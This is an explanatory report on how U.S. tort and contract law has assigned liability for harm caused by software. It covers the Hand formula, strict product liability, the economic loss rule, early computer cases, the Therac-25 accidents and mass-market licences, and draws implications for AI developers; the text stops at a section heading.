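# Who pays when software or AI causes harm: the software liability record and what it means for AI developers

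## How the law decides who pays for harm

Software liability law determines when the makers and operators of a computer program must pay for harm the program causes. For example, an accounting package may lose a year of invoices, or a hospital system may show a nurse the wrong dose. The cost may fall on the victim, on the developer (whoever designs, trains or writes a program or AI system) or on the deployer (a business that runs someone else's system or offers it to others). In the United States, victims have mostly borne the cost, especially when the loss was financial.

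Most of the rules are older than computers, and they apply to AI without any new statute. Most are state law, so they vary across the country. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today. A tort is a civil wrong, outside contract, for which a court can award damages.

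A person who suffers a loss has three main routes to compensation. A buyer can sue the seller for breach of contract. Someone hurt by another party's carelessness can sue for negligence. Someone injured by a defective product can sue its seller under strict product liability, without proving that anyone was careless.

### Contract and warranty

A warranty is a seller's promise about what it sells. For goods, the rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model sales code that state legislatures enact as their own law. The code was in force in 49 states by 1986, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.*, a ship-turbine case discussed below.

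Some warranties are express, such as a claim in a brochure, and others arise automatically. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Implied warranty* provision, which follows the model code, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. A buyer who wins a warranty claim can recover the full benefit of the bargain, including repair costs and the profits that working goods would have brought, if the seller could have foreseen those losses. Tort damages, by contrast, generally return victims to the position they were in before the injury.

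The weakness of this route is that the seller can exclude much of its liability by contract. Article 2 permits limitation clauses, which disclaim warranties or cap damages. Under the version that the Hawaii State Legislature (1965) enacted, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, but a limit on damages for commercial loss is not. Software licences came to rely heavily on these clauses. For commercial losses, courts also still generally require privity, a direct contract between the victim and the defendant. And Article 2 governs a program directly only if the program counts as "goods", a question the early computer cases had to settle.

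### Negligence

A negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and the breach must have caused damage of a kind that tort law compensates.

Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not a contract exists (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Causation is often harder to prove than this duty. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests and the program later injured someone, the victim has to show that the tests would probably have prevented the injury, for example by leading the developer to find and fix the fault. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

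The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a harbour accident. In January 1944 two men from a tug in New York readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, which then broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But her attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, and nobody on board noticed the leak. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent when

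B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $50,000 to repair a flaw that otherwise has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000, twice the cost of the repair, so a developer who leaves the flaw in place is negligent. The break-even probability is 0.5%. These figures are for a repair that removes the whole risk. If the repair only lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.6%, it saves an expected $40,000, and a reasonable developer could decline to pay $50,000 for it.

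Hand put no figures into his own formula. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight. Juries also tend to weigh the three quantities by rough judgement. The probability of harm is especially hard to estimate for an undiscovered software bug.

*Carroll Towing* also shows how courts divide a loss. The attendant could not have stopped the collision, but he could have prevented the sinking, so the court left the barge owner to bear one third of the sinking damage. Most states now apply comparative fault, under which a jury assigns a percentage of fault to each responsible party, including the victim, and reduces the award by the victim's share. If a patient suffers a $1 million injury and the jury puts 60% of the fault on a developer, 30% on a hospital and 10% on the patient, the patient can recover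 $900,000.

Who pays also depends on whether joint and several liability applies. Under that rule, the patient may collect the whole $900,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $300,000 from the hospital. If the hospital is bankrupt, the developer bears that loss. Many states have limited the rule by statute. Where it no longer applies, the developer pays only its own $600,000, and the patient goes without the rest if the hospital can't pay. When a loss involves several companies' systems, which rule applies can matter as much to the victim as the finding of fault.

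### Strict product liability

For much of the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the victim had bought the product from somebody else, so there was no privity, or contractual relationship, between them. New York's Court of Appeals largely ended that defence in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson, who had bought his car from a dealer, was hurt when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care when it knows that a badly made product will probably endanger people other than the buyer, and that those people will use it without testing it first. He wrote that the source of this duty was "in the law", not in any contract.

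MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless, which was not easy. The dissenting judge noted that the supplier had already delivered 80,000 wheels to Buick without one known case of defective wood. Victims can rarely reconstruct what went wrong inside a factory, and this difficulty became one of the main arguments for no longer requiring proof of fault.

The Supreme Court of California took that step in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit his forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give notice of a breach of warranty. Justice Roger Traynor ruled that the notice requirement was meant for merchants and did not bar an injured consumer's claim. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable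 in tort if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The aim was to place the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people who were "powerless to protect themselves". The court upheld Greenman's $65,000 verdict.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, soon put a similar rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. Restatements summarise the law that state judges make and bind nobody until a court adopts them, but courts widely adopted this section. The text, reproduced in Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm to a consumer or the consumer's property if the product was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the seller took all possible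 care and the victim bought nothing from it. The section did not settle whether bystanders could sue. A Kentucky court later ruled that they could, in an opinion reprinted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *402 A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2016). The court reasoned that sellers can insure against injuries and spread the cost through their prices. One judge dissented, objecting that the availability of insurance was no reason to make an innocent seller pay.

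The definition of a defect took longer to work out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which replaced section 402A in 1998, divides defects into three kinds, and Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the definitions. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a single bottle. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. The test for failure to warn is the same, except that it considers reasonable instructions or warnings instead of an alternative design.

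Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, because a court compares the product with the maker's own design, and how careful the maker was is irrelevant. A design claim challenges the design itself, which every unit matches, so the court needs an outside standard. Deciding whether a safer design was worth its cost comes very close to the negligence test of weighing B against P times L. Warnings pose a similar problem, since a seller could always have added another one. Design and warning claims therefore drifted back towards negligence. Ramakrishnan describes the usual tests for both as close to negligence in content, though some states still ask whether a product met the safety expectations of ordinary consumers. Software bugs will often fall under these negligence-like tests. Copies of a program are identical, so a flaw normally sits in all of them and looks more like bad design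 than like a manufacturing defect such as one cracked bottle.

An older form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify. They add that courts seldom extend the list of such activities, and usually decline to apply the doctrine to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

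### The economic loss rule

Courts usually don't make a seller pay in tort when its product merely fails to work, even if the seller would have to pay had the product broken someone's arm. Under the economic loss rule, purely financial loss is generally a matter for contract law.

*East River* gives the fullest reasons. Four companies had chartered oil supertankers whose turbines malfunctioned, damaging only the turbines themselves. Their original suit included contract claims, but after the manufacturer argued that it had been filed too late, the companies pursued only tort claims, seeking more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them.

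The court's first reason was that tort law exists mainly for safety. An injury to a person can be an overwhelming misfortune, while a business can insure against a broken machine. The court also thought commercial parties could divide the risk by contract. A buyer who accepts a weaker warranty pays a lower price, and a tort claim would let that buyer keep the discount and still recover losses the warranty excluded. Finally, the justices feared endless claims and warned that, without a limit, contract law "would drown in a sea of tort". If the charterers could recover for delay, so might the firms that subchartered the ships, and then those firms' customers.

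Some courts had ruled the other way because they thought it arbitrary to compensate lost profits when a defect also injures someone but not when it ruins only the product. They also believed manufacturers could predict and insure against product failure. The Supreme Court called these concerns legitimate but found the opposing arguments stronger. *East River* is a maritime decision, so it does not bind state courts in cases on land, though it follows the approach most states had already taken.

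The argument from bargaining is strongest when two companies negotiate a turbine contract. It is much weaker when a customer accepts standard terms on a screen, and it doesn't apply to a stranger who never had a chance to bargain. In the stranger's case, the justification has to rest mostly on the fear of unlimited claims.

Under the rule, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated it in *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a victim cannot recover in tort for damage to the defective product itself but can recover for physical damage to "other property". For software, much depends on what counts as "other property".

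### One bug, three victims

Suppose a developer sells a record-keeping program that occasionally writes over the wrong record. A design firm buys it and loses the invoices for $200,000 of work. The firm's copy runs on a shared server, where it also wipes the files of someone who has never dealt with the developer or the firm. A hospital uses the program to store drug doses, and a patient receives an overdose after the bug replaces their dose with another patient's.

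| Victim | Contract with the developer | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Open, within the limits of the licence | Probably closed | Probably closed |
| Stranger | Closed | Open if files count as property | Open if files count as property and the program counts as a product |
| Patient | Usually closed | Open | Open if the program counts as a product |

The firm might argue that its invoices are "other property" because they are not part of the program. A court could well answer that the firm bought the program to keep its records safe, so losing them is a failure to deliver what it paid for. The firm could then claim only under its contract, for whatever remedies the licence had not excluded.

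The stranger's claim depends on whether a court regards the files as property. The disk still works and nothing physical has broken, and *East River* is no guide because it concerned steel turbines. If the court regards the files as property, the stranger can sue for negligence, and the Kentucky reasoning about bystanders supports a strict liability claim as well. If it regards them as mere information, the loss is economic and the stranger may recover nothing. The stranger would then be worse off than the firm, which at least has a contract.

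The patient has the strongest claim, because the harm is physical and, since *MacPherson*, it has not mattered that the hospital was the buyer. The patient must still prove a breach, perhaps by showing that the developer declined a cheap repair, and can expect the developer to argue that hospital staff should have noticed an implausible dose. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness if the claim rested on a manufacturing defect, but strict liability would help less if the claim rested on design. Strict liability also applies only to a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on whether software is one; the most common answer seemed to be no, except where the software formed part of a physical object. The patient would therefore have a better claim if the same bug were inside an infusion pump than if it were on the hospital's computers.

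If the $10 million at risk consists of injuries to patients, a developer who skips the $50,000 repair can owe all of it in negligence. If it consists of customers' lost invoices, the repair is worth just as much, but the developer will usually owe only what it agreed to in its contract, which it normally drafts itself.

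## The first computer lawsuits, 1970s to 1991: why tort law passed software by

The usual plaintiff in an early computer case was a company that had bought a machine to do its paperwork and got wrong figures out of it. The company had lost money but nobody was hurt, and it had a contract with the seller, so the economic loss rule made contract law the obvious route. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software*, an undated survey for practising lawyers, found only a few reported tort decisions about computer failures. Most plaintiffs relied on warranties.

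Failures seem to have been common. An expert witness testified in 1979 that 40% of computer installations failed. *Computer Malpractice and Other Legal Problems* (Weikers, 1988) gives the same figure for the industry's early years, but the figure comes from an opinion in the same lawsuit.

### Goods or services

In 1970 Honeywell persuaded Triangle Underwriters, a New York insurance agency, to replace its IBM computer with a Honeywell H-110. Honeywell supplied the hardware, some standard programs and others that it wrote for Triangle. It promised a "turn-key" system, one that would work from the day of installation. When the system was first run, in January 1971, it printed a batch of invoices in which every figure was wrong. Honeywell's staff threw the batch away and printed another, which went out to Triangle's customers and brought many complaints. The staff kept trying to repair the programs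 until some time in 1972, then left. Triangle sued in August 1975, the year it went out of business.

By then more than four and a half years had passed since the first run. Article 2 of the UCC gives the buyer of goods four years to sue, while New York allowed six years for a contract to supply services, so Triangle argued that it had bought services. In *Triangle Underwriters, Inc. v. Honeywell, Inc* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York accepted that software was intangible but thought it closer to goods, because Honeywell had agreed to build and hand over a finished system, not to process Triangle's data itself. The Second Circuit agreed in *Triangle Underwriters Inc v. Honeywell Inc* (1979), so the contract claims were too late. It noted that the contract was titled as a sale of equipment and that Honeywell had charged only for hardware.

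The negligence claims were also filed too late, since New York allowed three years for them. Neither court considered whether Honeywell had been careless, or whether a buyer could recover this kind of loss by proving carelessness.

Triangle's only surviving claim was that Honeywell had lied to win the contract. A jury awarded Triangle $1,089,000, including $1 million for the loss of its business. The trial judge cut this to $35,000, the difference between what Triangle had paid and what the system was worth, because Triangle had not proved that the fraud caused the rest of its losses. The Second Circuit upheld the reduction in *Triangle Underwriters, Inc. v. Honeywell, Inc.* (1981).

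Courts elsewhere reached different answers on whether software counted as goods. Levy and Bell (1990), in *Software Product Liability*, found that judges tended to treat software as goods when the seller bundled it with hardware or sold it to a mass market, and as a service when the seller wrote it for one customer. Some judges looked at how the price was divided. In a Wisconsin case, a petroleum company had paid $59,828 for a custom program, and the court called the contract one for services because $55,968 of that was for labour and support. Developers argued both sides. Honeywell wanted its system to count as goods because that made Triangle's claim too late, whereas an Indiana programming firm, discussed below, lost at trial under Article 2 and then argued that it had sold services.

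The Third Circuit gave the most influential answer in *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* (1991). Advent had developed a system that turned engineering drawings into a computer database, and in 1987 it agreed to supply the hardware and software for Unisys to sell in the United States. Unisys pulled out within months to develop its own system, and a jury awarded Advent $4.55 million for breach of contract. On appeal, Unisys argued that the deal was a sale of goods and was unenforceable under Article 2 because the documents did not state a quantity.

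The judges agreed that software is a good. They reasoned that a program starts as an intellectual creation, but once it is on a disk people can move it and sell it, much like a recording of an orchestra. Neuburger and Garde (2004), in *Information Security Vulnerabilities*, quote the court's more practical reason, that Article 2 offers "a uniform body of law" on warranties, disclaimers and consequential damages. Unisys gained less than it hoped because the court found the contract definite enough to enforce and ordered a new trial under the correct law.

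Classifying software as a good gave buyers limited protection, because Article 2 supplies implied warranties but also lets sellers exclude them. It also didn't establish strict liability for injuries. "Goods" is a term in sales law, while strict liability under section 402A depends on whether something is a "product", and nobody in *Triangle* or *Advent* had been hurt. Levy and Bell thought that courts would be more likely to apply strict product liability to software if they called it a good under the UCC.

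### Computer malpractice

Disappointed buyers also asked courts to treat programmers as professionals, who can be sued for malpractice. Malpractice is negligence judged by the standard of a competent member of the profession, and the buyers hoped this standard would hold computer companies to a stricter duty than ordinary reasonable care.

Triangle raised the idea for a narrower purpose. In New York, the time limit for suing a doctor did not begin to run until a course of treatment had ended, because it would be absurd to make patients sue in the middle of it. Triangle argued that Honeywell's repair visits were a similar course of treatment and had continued through September 1972, which would have made its negligence claim timely by about a month. The Second Circuit refused to put sellers of machinery "in the garb of members of the learned professions". A patient has to trust the doctor,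 but Triangle's own staff ran the system and could see that it was failing. Weyrauch points out in *Applying the "Continuous Treatment" Doctrine to Data Processing* that the cause of a computer malfunction can take a long time to find. That is a fair reason for a later deadline in some cases, but Triangle's president saw the problem in the first printout and panicked.

The best-known refusal came from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey in *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corp* (1979). Chatlos made equipment for the telephone industry, and in 1974 a salesman from National Cash Register (NCR) told the company that a new computer would handle six functions, including payroll and inventory. The programmer NCR sent had not been trained on its disk system. He stored several parts records in one section of the disk, so deleting the record of a part withdrawn from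 stock also erased the others. In September 1976, eighteen months after the promised date, four of the six functions still did not work.

Chatlos had sued for breach of warranty and fraud, and added claims of "computer malpractice" and strict liability in tort only after the trial. The judge dealt with both new claims in a footnote. He declined to create a new tort merely because an activity was "technically complex and important to the business community". He did not rule on strict liability because Chatlos had already won on its warranties. The footnote therefore rejects only malpractice, though it is often treated as a rejection of tort liability for software.

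A buyer with a strong warranty claim had little need of tort law, as Chatlos's case shows. The trial judge awarded it $120,710.92, of which $63,558.16 was for knock-on losses such as wasted salaries and lost profits. In *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1980), the Third Circuit struck out the knock-on losses because the contract excluded them and both companies were experienced enough to have agreed to that. But it also told the trial court to consider the market value of a system that did everything NCR had promised. The trial court then awarded $201,826.50, more than four times the $46,020 contract price, and the Third Circuit upheld that award in *Chatlos Systems Inc v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1982).

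In *Data Processing Services, Inc. v. L.H. Smith Oil Corp* (1986), the Indiana Court of Appeals seemed at first to move in the other direction, ruling that Article 2 did not apply to a custom accounting system. Data Processing Services had agreed orally to write the system for a petroleum dealer. The system did not work, the dealer refused to pay the last bill, and each side sued the other. The court reasoned that the dealer had bought the programmers' skill, like a client seeking a lawyer's advice or a patient seeking treatment, rather than goods such as "seed corn, soap, or cam shafts". It held that anyone who offers a skilled service, including a programmer, implicitly promises the skill that well-informed members of the trade ordinarily have. The trial court had found that the firm lacked the necessary expertise and knew it, and the dealer kept its $33,000 award.

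Levy and Bell read the case as support for a professional standard. They called its key passage dictum, meaning a remark not needed for the decision, but the judgment rests on it. The court found that the contract included a promise that the programmers would be competent at their trade. A customer could sue for breach of contract if they were not. However, a stranger harmed by the program could not have relied on that promise. The court cited cases about builders and roofers alongside those about doctors and lawyers, so it did not reserve this duty for the learned professions. Because the agreement was oral, it contained no written clause capping damages.

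Two decisions applied the standards of established professions to computer work. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to accountants' published consulting standards after it helped a client choose an unsuitable computer system. The Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1985 that a programmer whose tax software had missed a change in the law could face the penalties that apply to a careless tax preparer. Neither decision created a standard for programmers. Levy and Bell attribute courts' reluctance to create one mainly to the fact that programmers have no licence, required education or regulator from which a judge could take a standard. In *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hosp.* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey again rejected a malpractice claim, from a hospital that said a developer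 had failed to deliver the system it promised. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Computer Malpractice Actions* treats the ruling as typical.

Plaintiffs could still sue for ordinary negligence, but they seldom won. According to Levy and Bell, proving that a developer had acted unreasonably was expensive, and developers could often blame the customer for bad data or untrained operators. Some courts also refused to hear negligence claims for financial loss between parties who had a contract.

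### Charts, a cookbook and a mushroom guide

The early cases that came closest to deciding whether software is a product involved publishers rather than computers. Jeppesen, an American company, sold charts that pilots use to navigate and to land in poor visibility. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983), a chart showed a full instrument landing system at an airport that did not have one, and the error led to a fatal crash. The Second Circuit held that the chart was a product because, in Levy and Bell's summary, Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and buyers were likely to rely on them without altering them.

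In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit went further. This time Jeppesen had copied a faulty landing procedure from the government, but the court still held the company strictly liable because the chart it sold was defective, regardless of where the error originated.

Courts treated books differently. In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a Florida court ruled that a bookseller was not strictly liable to a woman poisoned by an exotic ingredient in a cookbook recipe. The Ninth Circuit then had to reconcile the two lines of cases in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the book.

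The court ruled for Putnam. It said the concerns of product liability law are "focused on the tangible world", a phrase Neuburger and Garde quote, and feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. It also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The plaintiffs had cited the Jeppesen cases, but the court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another such tool. The case did not involve software, so the remark is not binding, though plaintiffs suing AI companies now quote it.

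The distinction is hard to defend on the facts of these cases. Putnam's book was also mass-produced, and its readers also relied on it unaltered, so the test in *Saloomey* would have covered it. Like the book's error, the error in the *Saloomey* chart was in its content rather than its drawing. The chart stated a false fact about an airport, much as the book misled its readers about mushrooms.

The cases differ roughly in how much the user has to think before acting. A pilot descending through cloud follows the chart more or less mechanically, while someone picking mushrooms has to judge whether a mushroom matches the picture in the book. Some software is like the chart and some is like the book. A program that opens a valve leaves the user nothing to judge, so it resembles a compass or part of a machine, while a program that displays an article about mushrooms resembles the book. An app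 that photographs a mushroom and labels it edible would be much harder to classify. The concern about free expression, which weighed heavily in *Winter*, also has little relevance to code that controls equipment.

### The Therac-25

None of these difficulties would have protected a developer whose software injured someone through a machine. In 1969, an Arizona court upheld a motorist's negligence claim after a faulty electronic controller turned every light at a junction green at once. The motorist sued the state highway department, a deployer in this report's terms, for failing to maintain the signals. In the 1980s, courts had the chance to examine a developer's conduct after a set of far more serious injuries.

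Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from the effects. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was owned by the Canadian government. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), partly from depositions in the patients' lawsuits.

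The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then evened out and weakened the radiation. For electron treatment, it used a beam roughly a hundred times weaker, which magnets spread over the treatment area. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way.

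That happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed the entry to "e" for electron. She was practised and did this in a few seconds. Meanwhile, another part of the program had started to set up the beam, which took about eight seconds because magnets had to move into adjustment. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it cleared the relevant flag too early and missed hers. The routine that positioned the turntable did read the correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Engineers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program running at the same time act in an unlucky order. Slower typists never saw the fault for this reason.

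The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested an underdose. The operator was used to frequent harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue, so the machine fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads but was later estimated to have received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. In April the same fault killed a second patient at the clinic. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the error, but the clinic's physicist and the operator did so by practising the edit until they were fast enough to trigger it.

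A separate bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a certain number was zero. During set-up it kept adding one to this number, which was stored in a single byte and so returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL repaired the bug by setting the number to a fixed value instead of counting.

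An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same race condition, but its independent circuits and mechanical interlocks shut off the beam when the settings did not match, so the error blew fuses rather than injuring patients. AECL left most of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The company's 1983 safety analysis assumed that any remaining programming errors could be left out of the calculation.

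AECL was also slow to accept that its machine was at fault. After an injury in Yakima in December 1985, it told the hospital that the damage could not have come from a malfunction or an operator's mistake. After the first accident in Tyler, its engineers said that the machine could not overdose a patient and suggested an electric shock as the cause. They also said they knew of no other overdoses, although AECL had investigated an injury in Hamilton, Ontario, eight months earlier.

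A patient would have had a strong case on these facts. The injuries were physical, so the economic loss rule did not apply, and the Therac-25 was plainly a product even if its software alone was not. A design claim usually requires a reasonable alternative design, and the Therac-20 was one. The patient could also have argued negligence under Learned Hand's formula, because AECL already knew how to build the missing interlocks and the possible loss was a life.

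The lawsuits ended in settlements, in which the victim takes a payment and drops the claim, so no judge decided who was at fault or wrote an opinion for later courts to follow. A trial could have shown how carefully a developer must test code it reuses, when it must warn other customers after an accident, and how much blame falls on a hospital whose staff have learned to ignore error messages, though it probably would not have decided whether software on its own is a product. Defendants have good reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose. The published law on software therefore came mainly from disputes such as *Triangle* and *Chatlos*, in which businesses argued about money.

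### What legal writers expected

Writers in the 1980s generally expected tort law to extend to software. *Computer Software and Strict Products Liability* (1983), a comment in the San Diego Law Review, applies the usual arguments for strict liability to defective programs. It points out that a victim trying to prove negligence might have to find one mistake among thousands of instructions without understanding how a computer works. The comment also answers the objection that software is intangible. It notes that several courts had treated electricity as a product, and that a thief can steal a program by copying it but can hardly steal a service.

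Roy Freed, a computer lawyer, had taken the opposite view in 1977. He regarded a program as a process, no more a product than a manufacturing method is. Levy and Bell raised a different objection, using the radiation accidents as their example without naming the machine. They wrote that medical software would probably rest on clinical judgements and rules of thumb, so its developer could no more eliminate every defect than a doctor could guarantee a cure. That may be true of a program that recommends a treatment, but it is not true of the Therac-25, whose faults were a mistimed flag and a counter that returned to zero.

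The comment and Levy and Bell were right that injuries would occur, but the tort law they expected did not follow. In 1990 Levy and Bell predicted that courts would test every theory of liability "in the coming years" and warned that the consequences for developers could be catastrophic. In 2004 Neuburger and Garde could find no decision holding software to strict product liability independently of hardware. They were writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes expansive liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues still found few decisions on the question in 2024. The treatment of software as goods had not carried over into tort law as Levy and Bell expected. Professional malpractice, for which they saw some support in the courts, also made little progress.

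The 1983 comment also warned that an injured driver might recover for a defective steering mechanism but not for a defective program that caused the same crash. This concern, too, proved largely unfounded, because courts could treat the whole car as the product. That helped people injured by machines, but it also let judges decide such cases without ruling on software by itself.

The courts had ruled out much less than the later reputation of these cases suggests. They had refused to treat programming as a profession and had applied sales law to many software contracts. No court in the computer cases above held that a person injured by a stand-alone program could not sue its developer, and none of the cases involved such a plaintiff. The common dispute was more like one that Levy and Bell describe, in which a construction company blamed a spreadsheet for a low bid on a $3 million contract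 and demanded $245,000 from the software's maker.

For disputes like that, Levy and Bell advised developers to disclaim implied warranties and limit the customer's remedy to repair, replacement or a refund. They were less sure about mass-market software, because its terms came inside the packaging and customers didn't sign them. They thought a court might well find such terms too one-sided to enforce, and recommended including at least a limited warranty.

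## Licences and statutes that kept losses with users, 1990 to 2010

By 1990 a business that lost money through a software bug could expect little from tort law, but it could still win a large award on a contract claim. Chatlos had won more than four times what it paid for its computer. Such awards depended on warranties, which developers increasingly excluded in the standard licences that came with each copy. Levy and Bell had doubted that such a licence would bind a customer who never signed it, but over the next ten years courts largely decided that it did.

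### What a mass-market licence contains

In the mid-1980s the developer The Software Link (TSL) printed its licence on the outside of the box. Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991) describes the terms. The customer bought only a personal, non-transferable right to use the program. TSL disclaimed every warranty except a promise that the disks were free from defects. A customer could exchange a faulty disk, but TSL accepted no liability for losses caused by using the program. Another clause made the licence the entire agreement, so customers could not rely on what a salesman had told them. Opening the package counted as consent, and anyone who objected could return it unopened within 15 days for a refund.

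Developers originally used the "no sale" term mainly to prevent software rental, rather than to limit liability for bugs. Copyright law let the owner of a copy rent it out, and developers feared that shops would rent programs overnight to people who would duplicate them. A shop that only held a licence would have no right to rent out the program. Congress restricted software rental in 1990, but developers kept using the licences. Courts commonly applied Article 2 to these licences despite the "no sale" term.

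Article 2 explains much of the remaining wording. A disclaimer of the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use must be conspicuous, which is why licences contain long passages in capital letters. A court may also set aside a limit on remedies if the permitted remedy proves useless, as when a developer promises only to repair the program and then cannot. Jeff Jinnett, a computer lawyer quoted in *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* in the construction trade magazine ENR, explained that developers therefore agree to pay direct losses up to the price of the licence, so that the customer always has some remedy. Under such a cap, a customer whose $500 program ruins $50,000 of work recovers at most $500.

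Many licences also specify where a customer may sue, or require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. A distant venue can make a small claim too expensive to bring, even if the warranty is generous.

### Terms that arrive after the sale

Step-Saver, the plaintiff in the 1991 case, assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices. It used TSL's program to run several terminals from one computer and sold 142 of these systems in about five months. Customers began complaining almost immediately, and at least twelve sued Step-Saver, which then sued TSL for breach of warranty. The trial judge ruled that the licence on the box had excluded the warranties.

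The Third Circuit reversed because the disclaimer came after the companies had made their deal. Step-Saver would order by telephone, TSL would promise to ship, and the companies would exchange a purchase order and an invoice, all without mentioning a disclaimer. Article 2 had abandoned the old common-law rule that usually gave the side that sent the last form its own terms. Under Article 2, a new term between merchants that would materially change the deal drops out unless the other side agrees to it. Step-Saver had twice refused to sign a similar disclaimer, and TSL had kept selling to it.

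TSL warned that losing would harm the whole software industry. Judge Wisdom was not persuaded that making developers "stand behind representations concerning their products" would destroy the industry, and suggested that TSL take the argument to a legislature. The court sent the warranty claims back for further consideration. The decision was a clear victory for a reseller that had openly refused the disclaimer, but ordinary customers have no one to tell that they reject it.

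Five years later, in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit considered an ordinary retail purchase. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version in a shop and resold the data online, although a licence inside the box prohibited commercial use. Judge Easterbrook held that the licence bound him. He reasoned that people often pay before seeing the detailed terms, as with insurance policies and airline tickets. The box had mentioned a licence, the program displayed it on the screen, and Zeidenberg could have returned the package for a refund. Easterbrook found that *Step-Saver* did not apply because it involved two companies with conflicting forms, while this case involved only one form.

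Easterbrook also argued on economic grounds that the licence terms were part of the product, like the number of telephone listings on the disc. He reasoned that customers who disliked the terms could buy from a rival, and that developers would raise their prices if courts rewrote the terms in customers' favour.

ProCD wanted to stop a customer from reselling its data, not to avoid liability for a bug, and nobody in the case argued that its terms were unfair. In *Software Liability* (1997), Cem Kaner, a software-testing specialist and lawyer who campaigned for customers' rights, pointed out that the court had not considered warranty disclaimers. He thought that enforcing a disclaimer the customer could not see before the sale would be "a major departure from UCC history".

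### The $1.95 million bid

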